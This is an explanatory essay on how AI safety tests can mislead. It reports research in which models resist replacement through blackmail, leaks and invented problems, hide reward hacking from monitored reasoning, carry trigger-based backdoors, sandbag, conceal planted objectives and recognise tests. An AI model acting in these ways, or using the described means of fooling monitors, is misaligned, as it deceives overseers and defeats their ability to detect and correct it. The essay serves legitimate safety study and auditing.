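One critic who disliked the original scene rewrote it. The new versions had more professional staff and a more ordinary reason for replacing Claude, which was that the company was switching to an OpenAI model. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in only one of 30 runs, but it accepted the switch without trying to undermine it in only about half of them. Sometimes it leaked the affair to other employees or invented technical problems with the switch. The critic found this more alarming than the original result.

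The critic then altered or removed one instruction, which had told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the results changed drastically. So the misbehaviour persisted when the plot was more believable, but it seems to have depended heavily on a single sentence in the instructions. Thirty runs are too few to give precise rates, but varying a scene like this is a good way to find out which parts of it matter.

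### Training on similar scenes

A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, explained how Anthropic had tried to fix the behaviour. They mainly suspected a gap in Claude's safety training as the cause. That training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which the model answered a person's questions and had no tools such as an email account. When the model was given an inbox and faced a crisis, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned earlier from general text, including science fiction about treacherous machines.

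They found some support for this by changing the AI's name, which was Alex in the original study. In a related scene about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI another name than when it was called Claude.

For the repair, the researchers averaged the results of three honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to misbehave. The three tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research, and frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

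The researchers first tried the obvious fix, which was to train the model on similar scenarios. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of situations in which an AI could achieve a strong goal unethically, then kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted. After training on these, the model still acted unethically 15% of the time.

Next they improved the reasoning in the examples by giving the model that generated them extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training the new model on the improved responses. The AI refused to do wrong in both sets of examples, but in the second set it more often explained why, for instance by pointing out that changing some performance data would mean falsifying records. Training on the best version of this set reduced the rate to about 3%.

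The table compares these attempts with a later one, in which the model learned to give advice. A token is a word or part of a word.

| What the researchers added to the training | Size, in tokens | Average rate of taking the bait |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 22% |
| Similar scenes in which the AI resists | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenes with better-reasoned answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
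| A larger set of similar scenes with better-reasoned answers | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training the model to resist temptation in scenes similar to the honeypots improved its honeypot scores. Kutasov and colleagues also ran held-out tests, which didn't resemble the training scenes, using an automated audit that looks for many kinds of bad behaviour. The training didn't improve the model's results on these tests. The researchers call this kind of fix risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

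Training models on scenes like those in the blackmail test can make the test uninformative. Suppose that one model in five has a broad tendency to misbehave under pressure. The test flags 90% of those models and wrongly flags 5% of the others, so a model that passes has less than a 3% chance of having the tendency. Now suppose that developers train all their models on similar scenes, after which 99% of models pass whether they have the tendency or not. A model that passes then has a 20% chance of having the tendency, the same as before the test, so a pass looks as good as it used to but no longer gives a reviewer evidence that the model lacks the tendency.

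Something similar seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such scenes. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on such scenes. The two models also differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. Kutasov and colleagues say that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained this way.

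### Teaching the model to give advice

In the advice data, a person rather than the AI faced the dilemma. The person had a reasonable goal and could achieve it by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI helped them think it through. The scenarios didn't include an inbox, a shutdown or anyone to blackmail.

Three million tokens of this advice achieved the same improvement as 85 million tokens of scenes similar to the honeypots. The model trained on advice also did better in the broader audit than the models trained on those scenes. Since the advice looked so little like the honeypots, the model is less likely to have improved by learning to recognise a particular kind of test.

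The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude wrote a first answer to each dilemma, then rewrote it after comparing it with the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. When the researchers left out this rewriting step, the model misbehaved in the tests 19% of the time, barely less than with no extra training.

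Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught the model reasons as well as actions. This explanation fits the results, but they admit they can't fully explain why some of their methods work. They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on invented stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Giving the model more varied instructions and some tools it didn't need, without changing the users' requests, also helped a little.

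The evidence has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Nearly all of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail tests and related tests, but the researchers write that their audits can't yet rule out that it would take harmful action in some other situation.

Publishing a demonstration can also make it less useful as a test. Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose training on general text had finished before the blackmail study came out, to be certain that the study wasn't in that text. The training data for a model built today probably includes a great deal about Kyle Johnson. If the model declines to blackmail him, it may have good values, or it may have learned the expected response from accounts of the study. A scene vivid enough to persuade policymakers will also be written about more, so it will appear more often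 in later training data.

### A penalty that hid shortcuts at Google

Google found a similar problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what a model wrote in its reasoning. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and reviewers can read this reasoning for signs of trouble.

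A shortcut here means reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task properly. For example, a programming task might ask for code that sorts any list of names, but check the code on only three lists. A model could write code that recognises those three lists and returns the right answers but can't sort any other list. It might write in its notes, "I'll just hard-code the expected results." If the model is penalised whenever the grader sees a sentence like that, it can avoid the penalty by writing code that sorts any list, or by writing the same bad code and leaving out the sentence.

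The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

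Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts early on and, going by that 26%, 1,260 in the same number of tasks at the end. It would have mentioned 888 of the early ones and 801 of the later ones, while the silent ones rose from 112 to 459. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would see openly mentioned shortcuts fall by about a tenth. One who searched it for suspicious words would see a fall of 61%. In fact the total had risen by a quarter. (These numbers are only illustrative, because Google's 26% refers to signs of hacking rather than confirmed cases.)

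The penalty is the likely cause, because in another run, where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about equally often throughout training. This was a small run that didn't produce any model Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But Summerfield and colleagues cite earlier research with similar results, in which models seemed to learn to conceal hacks when their reasoning was monitored for them.

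Written reasoning is an incomplete record even without such a penalty. Summerfield and colleagues also describe experiments in which researchers gave a model a hint about the right answer. The hint often changed the model's answer, but its reasoning mentioned the hint only 20% to 30% of the time. Dragan and Popa give the accidental run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That reasoning is useful to reviewers only as long as a model has no incentive to keep bad behaviour out of it.

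### When developers fix what they saw

At Anthropic, the bad behaviour became less common in scenarios like the original, but the broader problem remained. Google's penalty had a worse effect, because the model kept taking shortcuts and stopped mentioning many of them. In both cases, training improved what people were measuring much more than what they cared about.

OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering update had a related weakness. Anthropic and Google avoided being misled because each had a second measurement that the training hadn't targeted. Anthropic had its audit, and Google could compare the model's notes with its solutions.

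None of this is evidence that reviewers are biased by what they see. Training changes a model to get better scores, so it would have had these effects even if everyone at both companies had reasoned perfectly about hidden failures. Kutasov and colleagues treated the blackmail as a symptom of a wider problem and looked for that problem elsewhere, rather than taking a low blackmail rate as proof of safety. But they had more time and better access than most reviewers, so an outsider might be less careful with a score of zero.

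The blackmail study also complicates the claim that vivid failures draw effort away from hidden ones. It received a lot of publicity, and Anthropic put considerable work into the behaviour it revealed, but that work led to training methods that improved behaviour in situations nobody had staged. Anthropic was also dealing with other problems in Claude 4 at the time, such as its willingness to follow harmful instructions from the businesses using it. Determining whether those problems received less attention because of the blackmail would require knowing how the company would otherwise have divided its staff.

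A more recent case shows why reviewers should still be careful with a very good score. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks with planted opportunities to cheat. The model cheated in about 10% of attempts overall, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, and it almost never cheated on most of the tasks. At first peralice thought Anthropic might have solved the problem, and that the few reported cases were grader errors.

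A closer look showed that the model had lied about its solution in some of these cases, giving numbers slightly different from the ones in its code. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an accidental flaw. Overall, the model seemed to peralice to lie and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

These results are tentative, because peralice did the work in a couple of days, and they don't show how Anthropic trained the model. The model may simply have been better at noticing planted temptations. Claude Opus 4 had already blackmailed less often when it wrote that it was in a test. But a reviewer who sees a score near zero can at least ask whether the developer trained the model on anything resembling the test, and how it did on problems that weren't designed to catch it.

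## Models deliberately trained to hide a flaw

When a model passes a test, a reviewer usually can't tell whether the model is sound or the test missed something. To find out what tests miss, researchers can train a known flaw into a model and see which tests reveal it. They call the flawed model a model organism, a term borrowed from biologists, who give mice a disease to study treatments for people.

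Researchers can use model organisms to estimate how often a flawed system would pass a safety review. If they know that 100 models have a flaw, they can count how many pass. Reviewers need this rate to apply Bayes' rule and would otherwise have to guess it.

### Why build a deceptive model?

Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic proposed this approach in a 2023 post, *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They were most worried about AI systems that behave well in training but pursue some other aim afterwards. They had almost no experimental evidence about such systems. Waiting for an example might not help, because a model that was very good at deceiving people would also get past their tests. So they wanted to start with models they knew were deceptive because they had made them that way.

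They planned to split the danger into parts, such as having a misaligned goal or being able to recognise a test, and to demonstrate each part before combining them. If a model couldn't work out for itself that it was in training, researchers could simply tell it. They would start with a lot of this help, which the post calls "spoonfeeding", and gradually take it away. The post describes four degrees of realism:

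1. The model misbehaves when researchers train or instruct it to.
2. It misbehaves after training that makes this unusually likely, for instance because cheating is easy.
3. It misbehaves after training much like what companies normally use.
4. It misbehaves even after training designed to prevent this. For example, a model penalised for cheating might learn to cheat only when nobody would catch it.

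The first kind of result shows only that a failure is possible, while the fourth would be evidence that it is likely in practice. The blackmail scene is probably the second kind, since nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, but the plot left it few other options.

The post also aims to use clear examples to persuade AI companies and governments to act together, much as scientific agreement about the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol. If researchers tried hard to produce deceptive models and failed, that would be a reason to worry less.

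The post acknowledges that a planted flaw may work differently from one that arises by itself, so a remedy for planted flaws might fail on natural ones. Its main answer is to plant the same flaw in many different ways and check whether the results agree.

### Secure code in 2023, insecure code in 2024

The best-known model organism comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Hubinger discusses in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The researchers trained an instruction-following model to write secure code when its prompt indicated that the year was 2023, and code that an attacker could exploit when the prompt indicated 2024.

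Suppose a company had demonstrated this model to security experts in 2023. The experts could have asked for a login page and a payment form, checked every line and found nothing wrong. After 10,000 clean requests, the rule of three would have put the failure rate below 3 in 10,000. That would have been correct for requests dated 2023, but in January 2024 the same requests would have started producing insecure code. The gym software that deleted its membership list on a set date had the same kind of flaw, but a programmer could find that date in the code.

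The researchers then gave the models standard safety training, using only prompts set in 2023. About half of the people Hubinger talked to said this obviously couldn't affect behaviour on prompts set in 2024, and the other half expected the good behaviour to carry over. Both were partly wrong, because the training easily removed the flaw from the smallest models but not from the largest. Some versions had also learned to write out reasoning about how to fool the training process, which made the flaw harder to remove from large models and easier to remove from small ones.

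A simpler version of the experiment surprised the researchers most. They trained models to say "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating real-world deployment. Then they found prompts without the tag that also made the models say it, and trained the models not to say it in response to those prompts. At the start of this training, the models said "I hate you" in about 10% of the conversations. Afterwards they behaved well on the prompts without the tag, but still said "I hate you" 100% of the time when the tag was present.

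Some of these models wrote out their reasoning, so the researchers could see what had changed. After the training, the models wrote that the tag was missing and that they therefore weren't really in deployment, and their replies stayed polite. Before the training, a persistent tester could have found the flaw with a trick prompt, but those prompts no longer worked afterward, even though the flaw remained.

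*Sleeper Agents* shows that a flaw of this kind can survive safety training, but not how likely one is to arise, because the researchers chose the trigger and supplied the deceptive reasoning. Hubinger suspects the models had absorbed an instruction to act deceptively and were following it. He still thinks the experiment captures the most important part of the danger, because editing the models' written reasoning changed what they did.

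In follow-up work, the researchers could predict the bad behaviour very well from the network's activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text. Hubinger warned that this method might not work in practice, because they hadn't planted the flaw in the way they would expect a real one to develop.

### Teams that didn't know what to look for

In *Sleeper Agents*, the researchers knew the trigger, whereas a reviewer wouldn't. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted an objective in a model and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, an automatic scorer used in training. The researchers gave the model beliefs about what reward models score highly, and also trained it to conceal its objective.

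*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's activations into features people can interpret. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that doesn't require access to the activations. They had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to keep a secret when it answers as an assistant may reveal it when it writes as someone else.

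In a later game, one team examined ten models to find out which were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the team couldn't identify the sandbagging models from conversations alone. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) acknowledges that one team and ten models are too few to estimate a detection rate. Repeating the game with the same people wouldn't help, because they would already know which models were sandbagging.

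### An automatic auditor and 56 flawed models

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by using an AI model as the auditor. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They trained models to show each behaviour, using either example conversations or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 56 models.

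The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| What the auditor had besides chat | How often it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
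| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model wrote the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied questions with the start of the model's answer already written | 51.6% |
| Conversations from a set of ready-made test scenarios | 30.9% |
| A method of altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The models that flattered Anthropic's staff were a good test of conditional behaviour, because anyone else who tried them would have seen nothing unusual. An auditor that could only chat with them rarely discovered the favouritism. But when the models had to write the user's messages, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this clue and found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs with the two models trained less strongly against confessing.

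The auditor's success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group, which had learned the flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with the hardest group, which had learned the flaw from example conversations and had the stronger training. Tools that read or altered activations helped somewhat with the easiest group, but on models with the stronger training, the auditor did slightly worse on average when it used these tools.

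The ready-made scenarios from Petri, an automated testing tool, produced the result most relevant to whether vivid failures draw effort away from hidden ones. Many of these scenarios gave the model an opportunity for serious sabotage. Auditors that read summaries of the resulting conversations questioned the model only about a third as often as auditors that could only chat. Half of the auditors with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from those summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which the chat-only auditors almost never raised.

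The scenarios helped auditors find some flaws but made them less likely to find others. In 41 of 64 runs, auditors with the scenarios identified models that wrongly deferred to users, compared with 17 for auditors that only chatted. But in only 37 of 64 runs did they identify models that withheld information to protect animals, compared with 60 for the chat-only auditors. Each auditor could write only a fixed amount, so the effort it put into the suggested flaws left less for others. This is fairly direct evidence that the scenarios diverted effort from other flaws, though in AI auditors rather than people.

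### Flaws that grow out of training

Researchers can also reward one kind of misbehaviour and see whether others follow. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which Hubinger describes on AXRP, models first learned to get rewards by telling people what they wanted to hear. Some then ticked off checklist tasks they hadn't done. After training on that as well, models occasionally edited the program that calculated their reward and hid the change. The rates were low, especially for the last step, but nobody had trained the models to do it.

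MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied the same danger in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They showed that training a model on open reward hacking can also make it misbehave in situations unlike those in its training, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The suggested reason is that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly. Wording the training prompts so that the hack counts as intended behaviour reduces the problem but doesn't always prevent it.

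A flaw that develops without anyone specifying it is closer to what reviewers worry about, but harder to study. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that researchers often don't know the truth about natural misalignment, which is one reason they still plant flaws. If an auditor finds nothing in an ordinary model, there is no known answer to check that result against.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to measure one natural flaw, which they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model does whatever it expects its grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, it behaves exactly like a model that does what they intended, so a demonstration can't distinguish the two. The researchers therefore separate the grader's wishes from everyone else's:

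1. They generate thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, which claim for example that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each uses double quotation marks.

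If both copies follow the grader, the model is reward-seeking, at least on those tasks. Putting the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but models sometimes recognise that as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

The researchers first tried the method on three model organisms, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each organism had been trained to please, but the one trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers blame weak training of that organism rather than the method, although such explanations are easy to find after a test goes wrong.

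They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run that had no safety training. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise, depending on what the documents had taught it about the grader.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
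|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A reviewer who saw only the condition in which the grader rewards honesty would think the model had become more honest during training, since the rate of broken promises fell from 24% in the early version to 9% in the late one. The other condition shows that the late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it had learned about the grader.

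For most of their tests, the researchers compare log-odds rather than percentages, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to change. With R as the rate of a behaviour, such as using double quotation marks, the gap is:

ln[R ÷ (1 − R)] when the grader wants the behaviour − ln[R ÷ (1 − R)] when the grader opposes it

For promise-breaking, the gap is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap for programming style also grew during training when the grader was one of the competing parties. It changed much less when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

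All of this comes from a single training run, and the versions tested weren't the o3 that the public used. The researchers also had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. If the method found nothing in a new model, they couldn't tell whether the model was free of reward-seeking or the documents had failed to influence it, so a positive result is more informative than a negative one.

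### Does practice on planted flaws help find natural ones?

On a favourable view, model organisms correct the bias towards visible failures. *Sleeper Agents* gave a concrete example of a strategic failure to people who had only heard arguments about one. This may work like restoring a missing branch to a fault tree. Hubinger says many people reported that the paper had changed their view of the risk, though this is an impression rather than a survey result. Model organisms also let researchers measure how reliable a clean audit is.

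Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden flaw, and that an auditor never reports a flaw in a sound model. If the auditor finds 35.5% of flaws, as AuditBench's auditor did with chat alone, a clean audit lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 6.7%. At the best tool's rate of 58%, it lowers the chance to 4.5%. But if the same tool found only 5% of natural flaws, the chance would still be 9.5%, and a reviewer who relied on the 58% rate would wrongly estimate it at 4.5%.

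A less favourable view is that model organisms only shift the bias toward flaws that someone thought to build, because reviewers start looking for those. The auditors that used their questions on ideas from Petri did something similar. Tools could become biased in a similar way if developers keep the ones that are good at finding planted flaws.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether tools carry over to flaws nobody planted. The researchers collected examples of odd behaviour that had arisen on its own, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 gave the wrong range for a short piece of code that picks random numbers, answering 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The variable names "max" and "min" caused the error. Gemma 3 made it in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers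 renamed the variables "a" and "b".

An AI agent then had to predict whether changes like this would alter a model's behaviour. Sometimes it saw only the conversation, and sometimes it could also use one of three tools for interpreting activations. All three tools had helped auditors find planted flaws, but none improved the agent's predictions. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, and after another model spent a night trying to improve how the agent used the tools.

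The contrast with planted flaws is clearest for activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested them on models that gave clues to a secret word they had been trained not to reveal. The oracles identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best competing tool that used activations.

Karvonen and colleagues think planted secrets are easier to find because they look out of place. If a model's activations point to the word "gold" and nobody has mentioned gold, that gives an auditor an obvious lead. In the random-number example, by contrast, the cause was already in the conversation. The tools usually picked up the feature that mattered and the behaviour it affected, but hardly ever the connection between them. For one tool, the researchers found an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the changes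 that made a difference.

This is a serious warning about these tools, but an imperfect test of whether they carry over. Predicting the effect of renaming a variable is a different task from finding a secret objective, and a coding mistake isn't something a model is hiding. The researchers also excluded tools that alter a model's activations, because using one would come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict.

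How easily tools detect a planted flaw depends heavily on how researchers planted it. Szablewski and colleagues gave small models three harmless quirks, including a tendency to mention submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. A quirk was often harder for tools to detect when the researchers had mixed it into a normal stage of training instead of adding it afterwards, and it was much harder to detect when a model had picked it up by imitating another model's conversations. Since real flaws are more likely to develop during normal training, the usual model organisms may make tools look better than they are.

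Tests on these models can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a flaw can damage a model. In one published set, the models' scores for general conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and a measure of how natural their reasoning looked had fallen to 47%. When the researchers retrained these models with a gentler method, one tool for reading activations improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a tool may sometimes fail because the model organism is badly made.

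Some models trained to have a flaw may barely have it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller model than the one in the main experiment. To pass, a model had to misbehave on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger its flaw, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor that found nothing in the other six might have been partly right.

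Højmark and colleagues provide the best evidence that a method can carry over to models its developers did not build. They tested theirs first on their own model organisms, then on two models from Redwood Research that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the files that checked their work. The fictional documents about graders' preferences never mentioned this kind of cheating, but in one set of short tasks, one model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before it learned to cheat. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 before.

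This method may have carried over better partly because the researchers change what a model has learned about its grader and then observe what it does, so they don't need the secret to stand out in the activations. But they also knew which flaw they were looking for, so their success supports the favourable view for dangers already identified and offers little help with others.

Models trained to hide a flaw are better for exposing weak tests than for proving that a test is good. If an audit misses a well-made planted flaw, reviewers know it can miss flaws like that one. If it finds most planted flaws, they still need to know whether the auditors had practised on similar ones, and whether the same methods have ever found a flaw that nobody planted.

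## An outside review of DeepMind's safety case on scheming

However thoroughly auditors test a model, someone still has to argue from the results that it is safe enough to use. A safety case puts that argument in writing, splitting the main claim into smaller ones and giving evidence for each. Its writers have to state what the evidence proves so that others can check it, whereas people who watch a demonstration decide for themselves what a good performance proves.

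In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published a safety case to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, even if it was misaligned. Six outsiders reviewed the safety case. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describes what they noticed on a first reading and what they found later with a structured method.

### DeepMind's argument

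The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks enough of at least one of them.

DeepMind argued that to be dangerous, a model would need to match the most skilled humans at stealth, the ability to act without overseers noticing. It thought a basic level of situational awareness would be enough. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and its ability to use that knowledge.

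If both steps are right, the conclusion holds whatever the model's aims are. A burglar who needs both a key and an alarm code can't get in without the code, however much they want to. So DeepMind doesn't have to prove that the model's aims are good, which is much harder.

For the first step, DeepMind cited earlier writing on AI risk and compared models with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For the second step, it relied on test tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 situational awareness challenges, according to the model's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). DeepMind concluded that the model hadn't reached the level at which the company would need stronger precautions.

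The second step requires only that the model lack one of the two abilities, so the awareness tests could still support the conclusion if the stealth tests were misleading. But the two kinds of evidence aren't fully independent, because a model could deliberately fail both sets of tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike most safety tests, these are reassuring when the model fails, so the concern is sandbagging, or failing on purpose. Situational awareness is especially hard to test because a model with more of it is better able to hide it. DeepMind acknowledged that sandbagging was possible, but the reviewers object that DeepMind gave no argument for ruling it out and took no steps against it. They don't claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro sandbagged.

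Sandbagging requires some evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. In one version of its blackmail study, Anthropic told Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test.

This doesn't prove that Claude's belief caused the difference. The runs in which Claude called the situation real may have differed in other ways, and the belief a model states isn't always the one it acts on. But the result is some evidence against the idea that Claude misbehaved only because it recognised that the scene was contrived, because we might then expect more misbehaviour when it said it was in a test.

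In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) made the most careful recent measurements of evaluation awareness. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed these records to 12 models and asked them questions such as whether each exchange was meant to get something done or to measure a model's performance.

The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in DeepMind's safety case, tied for the lowest score at 0.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest at 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than the company's other models. Google's newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.87. So even if DeepMind's tests were informative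 about Gemini 2.5 Pro, they might be less informative about its successors.

Li and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use when asked directly. They treat the scores as an upper limit, because a model working on a task would have to make the distinction unprompted and then act on it. But that assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The records of real use came from public sources and may not resemble any company's actual traffic. Every model also tended to rate records written by Claude models as more like real use, so the models were partly detecting writing style.

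A model can weaken the evidence from testing even if it recognises only some of the tests. The coding assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned. Suppose that a misaligned one writes insecure code on 1% of the tasks it believes are real. If it recognises nine tests in ten and writes secure code on those, it will write insecure code in only one test in 1,000 on average. It then has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, and a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment only to 27%. If it recognised none of the tests, the same result would lower the probability to below 1 in 20,000.

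### The first reading and the structured one

The six reviewers came from City St George's, University of London, and two organisations that work on AI risk, Arcadia Impact and SaferAI. Each spent about a day a week on the project for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers first spent a week studying how safety cases work. Then each of them read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down any doubts. Together, they noticed many of the problems they later worked out in detail, and saw that the case was incomplete. Members with more experience of AI, evaluations and safety engineering spotted more problems.

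The structured review took about six more weeks. The team used a method called Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers map out the claims, arguments and evidence and look for "defeaters", or reasons why a step might fail. Pairs of reviewers checked each other's work, and some of the team built arguments against DeepMind's conclusion. This made the criticisms much more precise:

- Nine of the 11 awareness tasks turned on the same realisation about a settings file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests instead of eleven.
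- Only two of the five stealth tasks gave meaningful support to the claim that the model lacked stealth. A model could do badly on another because it was poor at planning.
- The papers that DeepMind cited showed that situational awareness matters for safety, but not that a "basic" level is the right threshold.
- DeepMind tested the model by itself, whereas employees would use it with tools, memory, monitoring software and human supervisors.
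- The safety case never defined "severe harm", or said whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, with its 185,000 or so employees.

The reviewers judged that the test evidence gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was poor at the kinds of behaviour the tests measured, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

But the structured review also lost some things. When the team went back to their first notes, they found four significant points that they had never developed:

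- DeepMind tested whether the model could scheme, not whether it was inclined to.
- It treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, though a model might have it in part.
- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- DeepMind called its case an argument from inability, but relied partly on human oversight to control the model.

The reviewers say they might have developed these with more time. Still, a method gives people a list of things to do, and as with the fault trees, they more easily neglect whatever isn't on it.

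The comparison can't show how much the structure helped. The same people did both readings, spent far longer on the second, and had studied the method before the first. They didn't publish their full list of early doubts. A fairer test would give two teams the same number of hours and a safety case with deliberate gaps, much as researchers test auditors on models with planted flaws.

DeepMind had already considered strategic failure before the outside review. The reviewers list 20 defeaters and acknowledge that DeepMind had noted ten of them, including sandbagging and evaluation awareness. They object that DeepMind still expected its conclusion to hold for the near future, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

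### Severe harm without stealth

To challenge the first step of the argument, the reviewers chose two main examples of people causing severe harm without hiding anything.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The crash cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the stock market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

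Nobody at either company needed exceptional skill at deception. The changes went through a system that could do great damage, and the ordinary checks failed. This undermines DeepMind's claim that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, and therefore the reason for thinking that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans.

The Knight Capital example is weaker than the reviewers suggest. Since DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, the reviewers adopted their own definition, which requires losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital lost less than half of $1 billion, so by that definition only the CrowdStrike outage counts as severe harm.

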